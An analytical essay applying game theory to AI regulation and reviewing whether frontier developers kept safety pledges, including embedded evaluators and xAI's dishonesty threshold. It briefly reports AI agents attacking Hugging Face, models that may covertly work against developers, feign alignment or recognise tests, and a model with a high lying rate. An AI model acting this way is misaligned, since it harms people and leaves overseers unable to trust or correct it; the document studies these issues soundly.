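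Quicker feedback can make cooperation harder when monitoring is imperfect. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, separate three changes that have the same effect when monitoring is perfect: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and shorter delays in reporting accumulated information. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate still helps, but the other two changes make cooperation harder when the interest rate is already small.

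Suppose the regulator collects signals for two periods, reveals them together and punishes the developer only if both are bad. A developer that complies has a 1 per cent chance of being punished in each batch. If it skips the safeguard once, the chance rises to 5 per cent. Because this increase is small, the developer must lose about 100 when punished, instead of about 10, to deter skipping. But a developer that complies now expects to lose about 1 per batch instead of 1 per period. At a δ of 0.99, this raises the best value the developer can get from 500 to about 550, compared with 600 without false alarms.

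The scheme fails at a δ of 0.9 because all the developer's future income is worth at most 60, so the developer cannot lose 100. The two-period batch needs a δ of about 0.95.

The developer must also not learn the first result before it makes its second choice. If it knew that the first result was good, it could skip the safeguard in the second period without any risk. Covert tests like those the GAO ran in 2026 meet this requirement, because the regulator can withhold the scores. Serious incidents do not meet it, because the developer often knows about them first, and a hole in a government server must be fixed at once, regardless of the effect on incentives.

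Wolitzky's notes add that the kind of news matters when the regulator reviews conduct very often. If the news is of accidents, which arrive at random but more often when the developer is careless, cooperation can survive frequent reviews because each accident is informative whenever it comes. The news may instead be of successes, which arrive at random but more often with effort, as when a developer's monitoring team reports misuse it has stopped. A week without such a report is almost no evidence of low effort, even if a year without one would be alarming. Cooperation that relies on shared punishments then breaks down completely as reviews become more frequent, whatever the interest rate.

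### Warnings before penalties

Regulators rarely suspend a licence after one bad audit, and the political scientist John Scholz argued in 1984 that they are often right not to. He treated enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a firm can comply or evade and an agency can apply the rules flexibly or to the letter. Both do better when the firm complies and the agency is flexible than when the firm evades and the agency is strict. The agency can reach the better outcome by starting out flexible, becoming strict after an evasion, and returning to flexibility once the firm cooperates. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed the idea in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Their "enforcement pyramid" starts with persuasion and rises through warnings and fines to the suspension and finally the loss of a licence. The regulator mostly uses persuasion, which works because firms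 know it can impose the harsher penalties.

Noise affects how the lower steps should work. Suppose δ is 0.9, the first bad signal brings only a warning that lapses after one clean period, and a second bad signal in a row means losing permission for good. A developer in good standing then expects to lose less than 2 by skipping once, because the warning will probably lapse before anything else happens. Skipping gains it 4, so it skips.

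A warning that stays on the record works much better. The first bad signal, or strike, brings no immediate penalty, and the second ends the permission whenever it comes. A developer with one strike has a value of 31.6, as under permanent withdrawal, and one with a clean record has 46.5. Because of this difference, skipping the safeguard carries an expected loss of 5.4, so the developer complies from the start and earns almost as much as under the three-period suspension. If the permission ended only at the third strike, the expected loss from the first would be only about 2.5, and the developer would skip the safeguard until it received that strike.

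Some real breaches may also be worth forgiving. A safeguard may be unusually burdensome in one period, perhaps because it would delay an urgent fix, and only the developer knows this. Levin found that when such burdens are hidden, it may be best to ask for the same effort in all conditions, even though that is inefficient. *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection* (Escobar and Llanes, 2015) models very patient players whose private circumstances change over time. These players forgive an apparently uncooperative act and treat it as information about the other side's circumstances, but they count such acts and start a punishment phase if the number becomes suspiciously high.

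With the probabilities from the running example, a regulator might review 20 periods and punish the developer only if at least six signals were bad. A developer that always complied would face about a 1 per cent chance of punishment, one that always skipped would face about a 98 per cent chance, and one that skipped in five of the 20 periods would face a 17 per cent chance. Counting bad signals is therefore good at distinguishing developers that always comply from those that always skip, but rather poor at detecting occasional neglect, which may be more important to detect when the model is dangerous.

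### When the relationship may end

The threat of losing future permission is weaker when the relationship may end anyway. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of ending after each period for reasons unconnected with the developer's conduct. A δ of 0.9 then falls to an effective 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. If the regulator could see every breach, this would still be well above the threshold of 0.4. With the noisy signal, however, the threshold is 2/3, so the bargain fails. A suspension cannot fix this, because permanent withdrawal is already the harshest response. With this signal, the bargain holds only if the chance of ending is no more than 26 per cent. If the regulator could raise q to 0.9, the threshold would fall to 0.48 and the bargain would hold even with the 30 per cent chance.

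Elections can end the bargain, and their dates are known in advance. Suppose each period lasts a year, a bad signal leads to permanent withdrawal, and an election every fourth year may bring in a government that scraps the scheme. If the chance of that is 50 per cent, a developer that skips in the election year loses an expected 4.1, barely more than it gains. At 55 per cent the expected loss falls to 3.6, which is less than the gain, so the developer skips. If that 55 per cent risk were spread evenly over the four years, it would be about 18 per cent a year, and the bargain could survive.

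If the regulator expects the developer to skip in the fourth year, when the election falls, then with these numbers the bargain also fails in every earlier year, as it would before a known last round. This happens whether the new government is expected to ban releases or to free them from all conditions, because in both cases its treatment of the developer will not depend on what the developer does now.

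A change of government may change the terms of a relationship without ending it, as happened with OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing agreements. Penalties that a court can impose after the scheme has ended would also help, since they don't depend on future permission, but they require proof of the breach.

A decisive technical lead could end the relationship from the developer's side. A company might expect its next model to make it so rich, or so important to national security, that no regulator would dare withdraw its permission. This belief can shape the company's behaviour even if it is wrong. A 30 per cent chance of escaping the regulator's reach has the same effect on the company's incentives as a 30 per cent chance that a new government abolishes the regulator, but the regulator can more easily anticipate the timing of an election.

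Growing stakes don't necessarily weaken the bargain. If all payoffs grow by 10 per cent per period, future permission becomes more valuable along with the temptation, and the effective δ rises from 0.63 to 0.69, just enough to restore the promise. The bargain is in danger when a temptation outgrows the income that follows it. With a δ of 0.9 and no risk that the dealings end, a three-period suspension can deter a one-off temptation of up to 4.7, and permanent withdrawal one of up to 11.4. If skipping the safeguard on one exceptional model brought an extra 12, the developer would skip it under either rule, even if it had kept its promise on every earlier model.

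## Can a developer show that it intends to keep its promises?

Some developers might turn down even that extra 12, because they value the safeguard for its own sake or take a longer view. A regulator would like to know whether it is dealing with such a developer before a tempting release. Suppose a developer is either compliant, and will keep the safeguard, or a cheat, and will skip it, and only the developer knows which. In the running example, the regulator breaks even on granting permission when it believes the chance of compliance is one-half, so a developer gains a lot by raising that estimate above one-half.

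### When talk is informative

A developer can say that it will comply. Economists call this cheap talk, because the developer can say it just as easily whether it is true or false, and nobody can check it at the time. Developers that intend to comply and those that don't both want permission, so they make the same promise, and the regulator can't use it to tell them apart.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that statements can carry information even when the speaker faces no penalty for lying, if the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing. Suppose the best scale of release for the public lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows it. The developer always wants a release 0.1 larger. It can't credibly report the exact figure, because if the regulator took such reports at face value, the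 developer would overstate the figure by 0.1.

The developer can, however, credibly say whether the figure is below or above 0.3. The regulator then permits 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. A developer whose true figure is 0.2 wants the regulator to permit 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it tells the truth. The dividing line is 0.3 because a developer with that true figure wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. If the developer wanted 0.25 more than its true figure, instead of 0.1 more, the regulator could learn nothing from its statements alone.

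A regulator can therefore learn something from what developers say about dangers that both sides want to avoid, and more from an admission that hurts the developer making it. Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, provides for public risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic can use these reports to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. A regulator should take such a statement seriously, though it would embarrass Anthropic less than an admission about its own models. A developer's assurance that it will keep its promise is much less informative, because every developer wants the regulator to believe it.

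### A signal that costs a cheat more

Michael Spence argued in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that employers can learn about a graduate's ability from a degree even if the student learned nothing useful. Studying is easier for able people, so a degree can be worth the effort for them and not for others. A signal distinguishes two kinds of sender if one kind gains by sending it and the other would lose.

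Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that any developer that admits a resident evaluator loses 1 unit of value in staff time and secrecy. A developer that is cheating also faces a 20 per cent chance that the evaluator will expose it, and would then lose another 20 units, so its total expected loss is 5. If the regulator rewards developers that admit an evaluator with something worth 3, such as faster reviews, a compliant developer gains 2 overall by admitting one, while a cheat would expect to lose 2, so only the compliant developer does so. Any reward between 1 and 5 would have the same effect.

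The reward for admitting an evaluator has to stay small. If permission depended on admitting one, a developer that planned to cheat would still do it, because it would gain 10 and lose 5. The chance of exposure would have to exceed 45 per cent to deter it. With a reward of 3, the chance would only have to exceed 10 per cent.

### The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised

On 12 September 2026, both companies promised to send roughly this signal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would, among other things, report incidents and check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, badges and company computers, and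 would publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt the approach too.

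When they were made, neither announcement showed an intention to keep promises, since a developer that planned to break them could have made either one. Anthropic's was a little riskier to break, because it included terms that outsiders could later compare with the actual arrangements.

Those arrangements took some negotiation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The negotiations provide little evidence about either company's intentions, because a compliant developer also has trade secrets to protect.

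On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had brought in six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may state publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

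This arrangement is probably harder on a developer that intends to break its promises than on one that intends to keep them. Six people who work in the office and can talk to staff seem to have a better than one-in-ten chance of noticing that a promised safeguard is missing. But METR is the only evaluator with this much access, and evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. A developer that cheats would also have less to fear from an evaluator that is its business partner. The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

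OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of "deep access", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. Each organisation has a defined task:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.
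- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a narrower task than the one METR had proposed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, can talk only to certain people, and are there for short pilots. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

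That omission matters most for this question. A developer that had broken a commitment would risk little by letting outsiders study something else, but more by letting them study the area where it had broken the commitment. If OpenAI knew that its models had tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use, it would be strange to invite Apollo to look for that. The agreements are therefore decent evidence that OpenAI isn't hiding a known problem in the areas they cover, but weak evidence about its other promises.

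Even evaluators with good access may miss things or leave them out of their reports. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to apply beyond the specific settings tested. His organisation and METR investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But Reuters reports that they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report. If such problems cut the chance of exposure from 20 to 5 per cent, a cheat expects to lose 2 rather than 5 by admitting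 the evaluator, so it too will do so for a reward of 3.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes making embedded evaluators part of AI legislation. If the law required developers to admit evaluators, doing so would no longer show that a developer intends to keep its promises, because one that planned to cheat would have to admit them too. The requirement would also make cheating riskier for every developer, so the regulator would have less need to know which ones plan to cheat. That seems a good trade if the law also specifies what the evaluators may see and publish.

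### Bonds, disclosure and whistleblowers

A developer could also post a bond, a sum of money that it forfeits if it breaks its promise. In the running example, the noisy signal is bad 10 per cent of the time if the developer complies and 50 per cent if it skips the safeguard. If a bad signal is enough to forfeit a bond of 20, a compliant developer expects to lose 2 and a cheat expects to lose 10, so with a reward between 2 and 10 for posting the bond, only the compliant developer expects to gain. Requiring the regulator to prove the breach in court first would make the compliant developer safer, but it would also protect the cheat, which would expect to lose only 1 if the chance of proof were one in twenty.

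Even a nonrefundable fee can separate the two kinds of developer if they differ in patience. Suppose the regulator sees every breach and then withdraws permission permanently. A developer with a discount factor δ of 0.8 that complies can expect 6/(1 − 0.8), or 30, from its permission. An impatient developer that plans to skip the safeguard immediately can expect 10. Only the first developer would find a fee of 15 worth paying.

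Amodei makes a claim of this sort in his second essay, where he writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, the company probably expects to be around for a long time and to benefit from being trusted. But while a regulator can measure a fee, it has to rely largely on the company's own estimate of forgone revenue.

Disclosure can reveal how safe developers are without any fee or penalty. Suppose each developer has a verifiable safety score from 1 to 10, and the regulator knows that it has one. Developers with a 10 will publish it. The regulator then knows that those who stay silent have at most a 9, so developers with a 9 publish too, and so on, until the regulator can infer that any silent developer has a 1. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

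It fails if the regulator doesn't know what evidence exists, or if the developer chooses which tests to run. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's concession that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of some redacted reports, but GovAI explains that this applies only to a "highly capable" model, a very high bar, and only if Anthropic itself deems the report "significantly redacted".

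The evaluators' terms partly address this by letting the evaluators disclose when a developer withholds information. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

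Protecting whistleblowers is riskier for a developer that cheats than for one that complies, because the cheat's staff have more to report. Suppose 100 employees know about a skipped safeguard and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 63 per cent. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 10 per cent. A compliant developer that protects its staff faces only the occasional mistaken complaint.

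How a company treats staff who talk to outsiders is harder to interpret. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Mishandling secrets might be a careful company's real reason for firing someone or a dishonest company's pretext, so the dismissals alone are weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions. They may still discourage others from coming forward. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak.

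### What a good record proves

A regulator can also judge a developer by its past conduct. Suppose the regulator starts with even odds that the developer complies, and an audit comes back clean with probability 0.9 if the developer complies and 0.5 if it does not. Each clean audit then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After five clean audits, the odds are 1.8⁵, or about 18.9 to 1, and the regulator is about 95 per cent confident that the developer complies. A regulator that started at 10 per cent would be only about 68 per cent confident.

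A bad audit multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. After the five clean ones, it cuts the regulator's confidence from 95 to 79 per cent, and the developer needs three more clean audits to make up for it. The calculation assumes the audits are independent. If the same auditor uses the same weak test five times, the five results may provide little more evidence than one clean audit, which would raise the regulator's confidence only to about 64 per cent.

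A developer that cares only about its income may keep a promise just to be trusted later. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson in one paper, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in another, worked out this logic for a chain store that faces one potential competitor after another. A price war loses money, so a store known to be rational would give in to the last competitor, since no later ones remain to be deterred. Fighting the one before would then deter no one either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. But if competitors see a small chance that the store likes to fight, a rational store will fight the early ones to keep later ones unsure.

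The same small doubt can keep the bargain with a developer from failing when there is a known last round. Suppose the regulator sees every breach and judges each round on its own. It believes with probability μ that the developer is principled and always keeps its word. Otherwise the developer is an opportunist, with a δ of at least 0.4. An opportunist skips in the last round, so the regulator grants permission in that round only if μ is at least one half.

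With two rounds left, a regulator with a lower μ can still grant permission. The opportunist keeps the safeguard just often enough that doing so raises the regulator's belief that the developer is principled to one half. By the rule for updating beliefs, the total chance that the developer keeps the safeguard is then 2μ, so a μ of one quarter is enough. Each additional round halves the required μ. With seven rounds left, a 1 per cent chance that the developer is principled is enough. Given that chance, the opportunist in a 20-round game keeps its word for certain in the first 13 rounds.

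Drew Fudenberg and David Levine generalised the idea in 1989, showing that a very patient player can do nearly as well as if it could publicly commit itself, provided the others see some chance that it is the principled kind. If the regulator thinks a breach more likely than not and the developer then complies, the regulator's belief that the developer is principled at least doubles. If that belief starts at 1 per cent, the developer can defy the regulator's expectations in this way at most six times. Their 1992 paper extended the result to cases where others observe the player's actions imperfectly.

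But a regulator that withholds permission never sees how the developer would use it, so its belief about the developer's intentions never changes. A developer needs some permission to earn a reputation, which is another reason to start with limited permission.

### A record that an opportunist can copy

The 95 per cent figure holds only if there are just two kinds of developer and each behaves the same way in every round. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) describes an adviser who may secretly be an enemy. The enemy gives honest advice on minor matters to build trust, then lies when enough is at stake. A developer could likewise keep its promises on modest models and break them on a model with higher stakes.

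Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer is sincere, a 25 per cent chance that it always skips, and a 25 per cent chance that it is an opportunist that complies until the stakes are high. Five clean audits on low-stakes models nearly rule out the developer that always skips. But a sincere developer and an opportunist are equally likely to produce those results, so the chance that the developer is sincere rises only to about 66 per cent, and further clean audits can never raise it above two-thirds. If a breach on the next model would mean a loss of 50 for the regulator instead of 5, the regulator needs 91 per cent confidence to grant permission, which is more than audits on low-stakes models can provide.

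A developer gives more useful evidence of its intentions when it loses money by keeping a promise, for example by delaying a profitable release because a safeguard isn't ready. An opportunist would be reluctant to do this, but might if it expected a larger gain later. Changing a promise can also damage a developer's reputation. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers saw Anthropic's revision of its policy as a broken commitment.

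*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) shows that an opportunist facing noisy monitoring cannot keep a false reputation forever. If a regulator is 95 per cent sure that a developer is principled, one bad audit lowers that to 79 per cent. This is still well above one half, so an opportunist can skip the safeguard once with little risk of losing its permission. A second bad audit in a row would lower the figure to 43 per cent. An opportunist that keeps skipping the safeguard fails more audits than a principled developer, and over a long enough period the regulator can tell the two apart.

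The theorem assumes that the developer's character never changes, that any audit result is possible whatever the developer does, and that enough results would distinguish its actions in the long run. The other side is a series of short-lived players who each care only about their own round, though the same economists extended the result to a long-lived player in 2007. The theorem doesn't specify how long a false reputation takes to disappear, so one might last for years.

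It also applies only to conduct that the developer could not keep up if everyone knew it was an opportunist. A developer that complies because of the threat of suspension can keep complying even if no one believes in its good character.

Companies can change character when they get new managers or list their shares. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance before each audit that new management has taken over, and that new management is as likely to skip as to comply. Then no run of clean audits can make the regulator more than about 94 per cent confident. Older audits are weaker evidence than recent ones, so the developer has to keep earning its reputation.

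### Letting developers sort themselves

A regulator can design a choice that reveals which developers intend to keep their promises, instead of waiting for them to signal it. Economists call this screening. For example, a regulator might offer a fast review to developers that accept a resident evaluator and a slow one to those that don't. Because the regulator sets the terms, it can keep the reward just above the compliant developer's cost of 1, instead of offering 3.

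In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator that can only test a model from the outside can design such a choice perfectly. In their model, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence caps what the developer may earn, and the cap depends on how its model does in later tests. The menu works perfectly if every non-compliant developer expects to lose money on every licence and stays out, while every compliant developer can find a licence that pays.

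For example, a regulator might require a pass rate above 90 per cent and charge a fee of 9 for a licence. The licence lets the developer earn 10 if its model passes one randomly chosen test and nothing if it fails. A developer with a pass rate of 95 per cent expects to earn 9.5, so it buys the licence, while one with a pass rate of 85 per cent expects to earn 8.5 and does not. The regulator learns very little from a single test, but developers below the standard exclude themselves because they know their own pass rates.

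With more tests, the developer can in effect bet on its own compliance. The licence is initially worth the fee, and its value changes with each result. Suppose a pass multiplies the value by 1.05 and a failure by 0.55. At a pass rate of 90 per cent, the expected value stays level, since 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. At 95 per cent, it grows by 2.5 per cent per test and reaches almost 12 times the fee after 100 tests, ignoring the paper's cap on earnings. At 85 per cent, it falls to about 8 per cent of the fee after 100 tests.

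The paper proves that a perfect menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant test patterns is closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, so a developer exactly on the threshold counts as non-compliant. Convexity means that any random mixture of non-compliant patterns is also non-compliant. Statisticians call such a set of probability distributions a credal set. Convexity is necessary because expected earnings are averages, so a licence that would lose money for developers with either of two test patterns would also lose money for a developer with any mixture of them. A licence that deters the two non-compliant developers therefore can't attract the one with the mixture, even if the rules count that developer as compliant.

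A developer can pass a checklist without improving any of its models. Suppose the checklist requires a model to pass more than 90 per cent of tests in both cybersecurity and biology. One model scores 100 per cent in cybersecurity and 85 in biology, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. But if the developer answers each request with one of the two models, chosen at random, it averages 92.5 per cent in both subjects and passes.

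The regulator can close the loophole by requiring an average above 95 per cent across the two subjects, which excludes every mixture of failing models. This also excludes an honest developer that scores 94 per cent in both. Singh and colleagues describe this kind of conservative rule as one solution. The other is to start with a different measure, such as a weighted average, and accept that it may not capture everything the regulator cares about.

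The experiments are small. In one, a simulated developer mixes three prohibited patterns and gets a licence from a regulator that checks for each pattern separately, but not from one that also prohibits the mixtures. Another uses a standard set of bird photographs whose training data shows 95 per cent of waterbirds against water. The non-compliant model often relies on the background to identify the bird, and the compliant model does so less. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the compliant model's licence grows to the cap, while the non-compliant model never recovers its fee.

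For frontier models, the convexity test is probably the most useful part. A regulator could apply it to a proposed checklist before adopting it, and could use the licences for narrow properties that it can test many times, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests in biology. A regulator cannot use the scheme to check whether the developer guards the model's weights or monitors its internal use, because these don't show up in the model's answers. The scheme also depends on tests representing ordinary use, which they may not do if a model can recognise a test. Anthropic wants evaluators who can detect a model that only pretends to be aligned, according to Infobae.

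The price cap is another difficulty because it limits only what a developer earns from sales. A frontier developer also profits from a model through its share price and by using it to build the next one, so a non-compliant developer might accept a loss on the licence. The scheme doesn't physically keep anyone out, and it relies on developers knowing how their models behave. A developer that sincerely overestimates its model's safety will expect to make money, so it will pay the fee and enter the market.

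## Have AI developers kept their promises?

Licence menus of this kind are mostly theoretical, but frontier developers have made promises to governments since 2023, and researchers have tried to find out whether the companies kept them.

AI developers made their first big set of promises in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned each of 30 phrases from the commitments into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company got the point if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers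 scored every case separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 52 per cent in Wang and colleagues' abstract and 53 in the full text. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13. The averages for the eight commitments vary even more than the companies' scores.

| Commitment | Average score | Part of the reason |
|---|---|---|
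| **Marking AI-made sound and images** | 92% | companies that make neither passed automatically |
| **Public reporting** | 64% | all 16 described what their models can do |
| **Research on risks to society** | 55% | the wording is vague, so modest steps counted |
| **Sharing information** | 53% | all 16 had joined the same government-run consortium |
| **Testing models by attacking them** | 35% | only two companies showed that they covered every listed risk |
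| **Helping with society's greatest challenges** | 35% | none showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
| **Rewarding outsiders who report flaws** | 34% | eight companies scored zero |
| **Securing model weights** | 17% | eleven companies scored zero |

The last figure counts Palantir's score as zero. Elsewhere the paper gives Palantir full marks for securing weights. Using that score would raise the average to 23 per cent, still the lowest of the eight.

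### What a zero means

Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company may guard its model weights well without saying so, partly because describing its defences would help a thief. A score of zero therefore means the researchers found no public proof of compliance, which is weaker than evidence of a breach. Some signatories also had few weights to guard, since they mostly build on other companies' models.

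A company's silence is stronger evidence of a broken promise when a compliant company would be more likely to publish proof. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all companies secure their weights properly, that 30 per cent of those publish proof, and that none of the others do. If a company publishes nothing, there is still a 41 per cent chance that its weights are secure. But if 95 per cent of compliant companies would publish proof, as they might for a promise that makes good advertising, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. The low score for weight security is therefore much weaker evidence of broken promises than an equally low score for public reporting would have been.

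The method can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. A year after the first signing, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar complaint in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. He said the promise on "bug bounties", or rewards for reporting flaws, was so vague that a company could exclude many problems with its models and arguably still comply.

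Wang and colleagues measure how much of its compliance a company can demonstrate from its own publications. That probably favours big companies with staff to write them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 for the other ten.

### Pledges that companies withdrew

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides evidence from after 2024, covering nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that range from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protection. The reviewers decided how much each indicator should count. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

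The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic's rewritten policy only requires the company to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's policy also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its pledge.

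The institute is an advocacy group, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that it has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, a French company that came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their weights. Critics could also object to some of the indicators, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now and whether it answered the institute's own survey. So I would not put much weight on the difference between a C and a D.

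 The finding about pause pledges is sturdier, because it rests on published policies that anyone can compare with their earlier versions.

A count of broken promises will miss any pledge that a company withdraws before breaking it. If a model later reaches the threshold in the withdrawn pledge, a watchdog has no promise left to enforce.

Other promises have come due. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write policies explaining how they would assess severe risks and at what thresholds they would act. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found that two of them, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), had not published a safety framework. This is one of the clearest failures on record, and outsiders could detect it without access to a data centre.

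It is less clear whether Google has kept its promise to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google updated its Deep Think mode in February 2026 and the score on one reasoning test rose to 84.6 per cent, from 31.1 for the Gemini 3 Pro model. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, then that it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety document, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns on such cases. If Google did run the extra evaluations, it may have kept the substance of its promise without giving outsiders a way to confirm it.

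### xAI's honesty limit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not sign the White House commitments of 2023 but did sign those at Seoul, which included transparency about risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported that it then released its Grok 4 model without a public safety report. Its safety framework was slow to arrive as well. In a draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) planned an update within three months, and the next version took six.

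The new version, which xAI (2025) dated 20 August, included a numerical criterion for deploying a system, which is rare in these documents. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the criterion as a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. About a week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. Gallagher lists this under "ignoring the rules", and Drew also reported a violation in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

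xAI gave its own view in the document it published with the model. According to a passage quoted in the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company intended the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant, so the MASK results did not "currently pose serious concerns". Gallagher paraphrases this as a claim that the threshold didn't apply. The quoted words are softer than that, since they play down the result without claiming an exemption.

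xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) weakens the argument about scope. Customers can use the model as a general-purpose chat model, and xAI gives this as its reason for running most of the same evaluations as for Grok 4. Gallagher adds that losing control of a model is arguably a bigger danger when it acts on its own, as coding agents do. In xAI's favour, the card describes the model as weaker than Grok 4 in dangerous capabilities, and the framework refers only to thresholds that the company "may utilize". That wording could excuse almost any release, so a regulator has good reason not to accept it.

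By the plain wording of the criterion, xAI missed its own limit. It is harder to say whether xAI reneged, since a company that wanted to hide a breach would hardly have published the figure, and xAI may have sincerely thought the test irrelevant to a coding tool. AI Lab Watch, a critic of the framework, says that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The release may have done little harm, but it showed that xAI would set its limit aside the first time the limit would have blocked a release.

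xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a rate that Gallagher puts at 49 per cent. She calls this an honesty rate, but her comparison with the threshold makes sense only if she means dishonesty. A score just inside the limit could mean that xAI had started to take the limit seriously, or that it had trained the model to pass this particular test.

No law required xAI to follow its framework in August 2025. In the version issued that December, xAI (2025) states that it complies with California's SB 53, so the state's attorney general could take action over a similar failure to follow it today.

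### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI has also shown restraint that delayed its own work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August.

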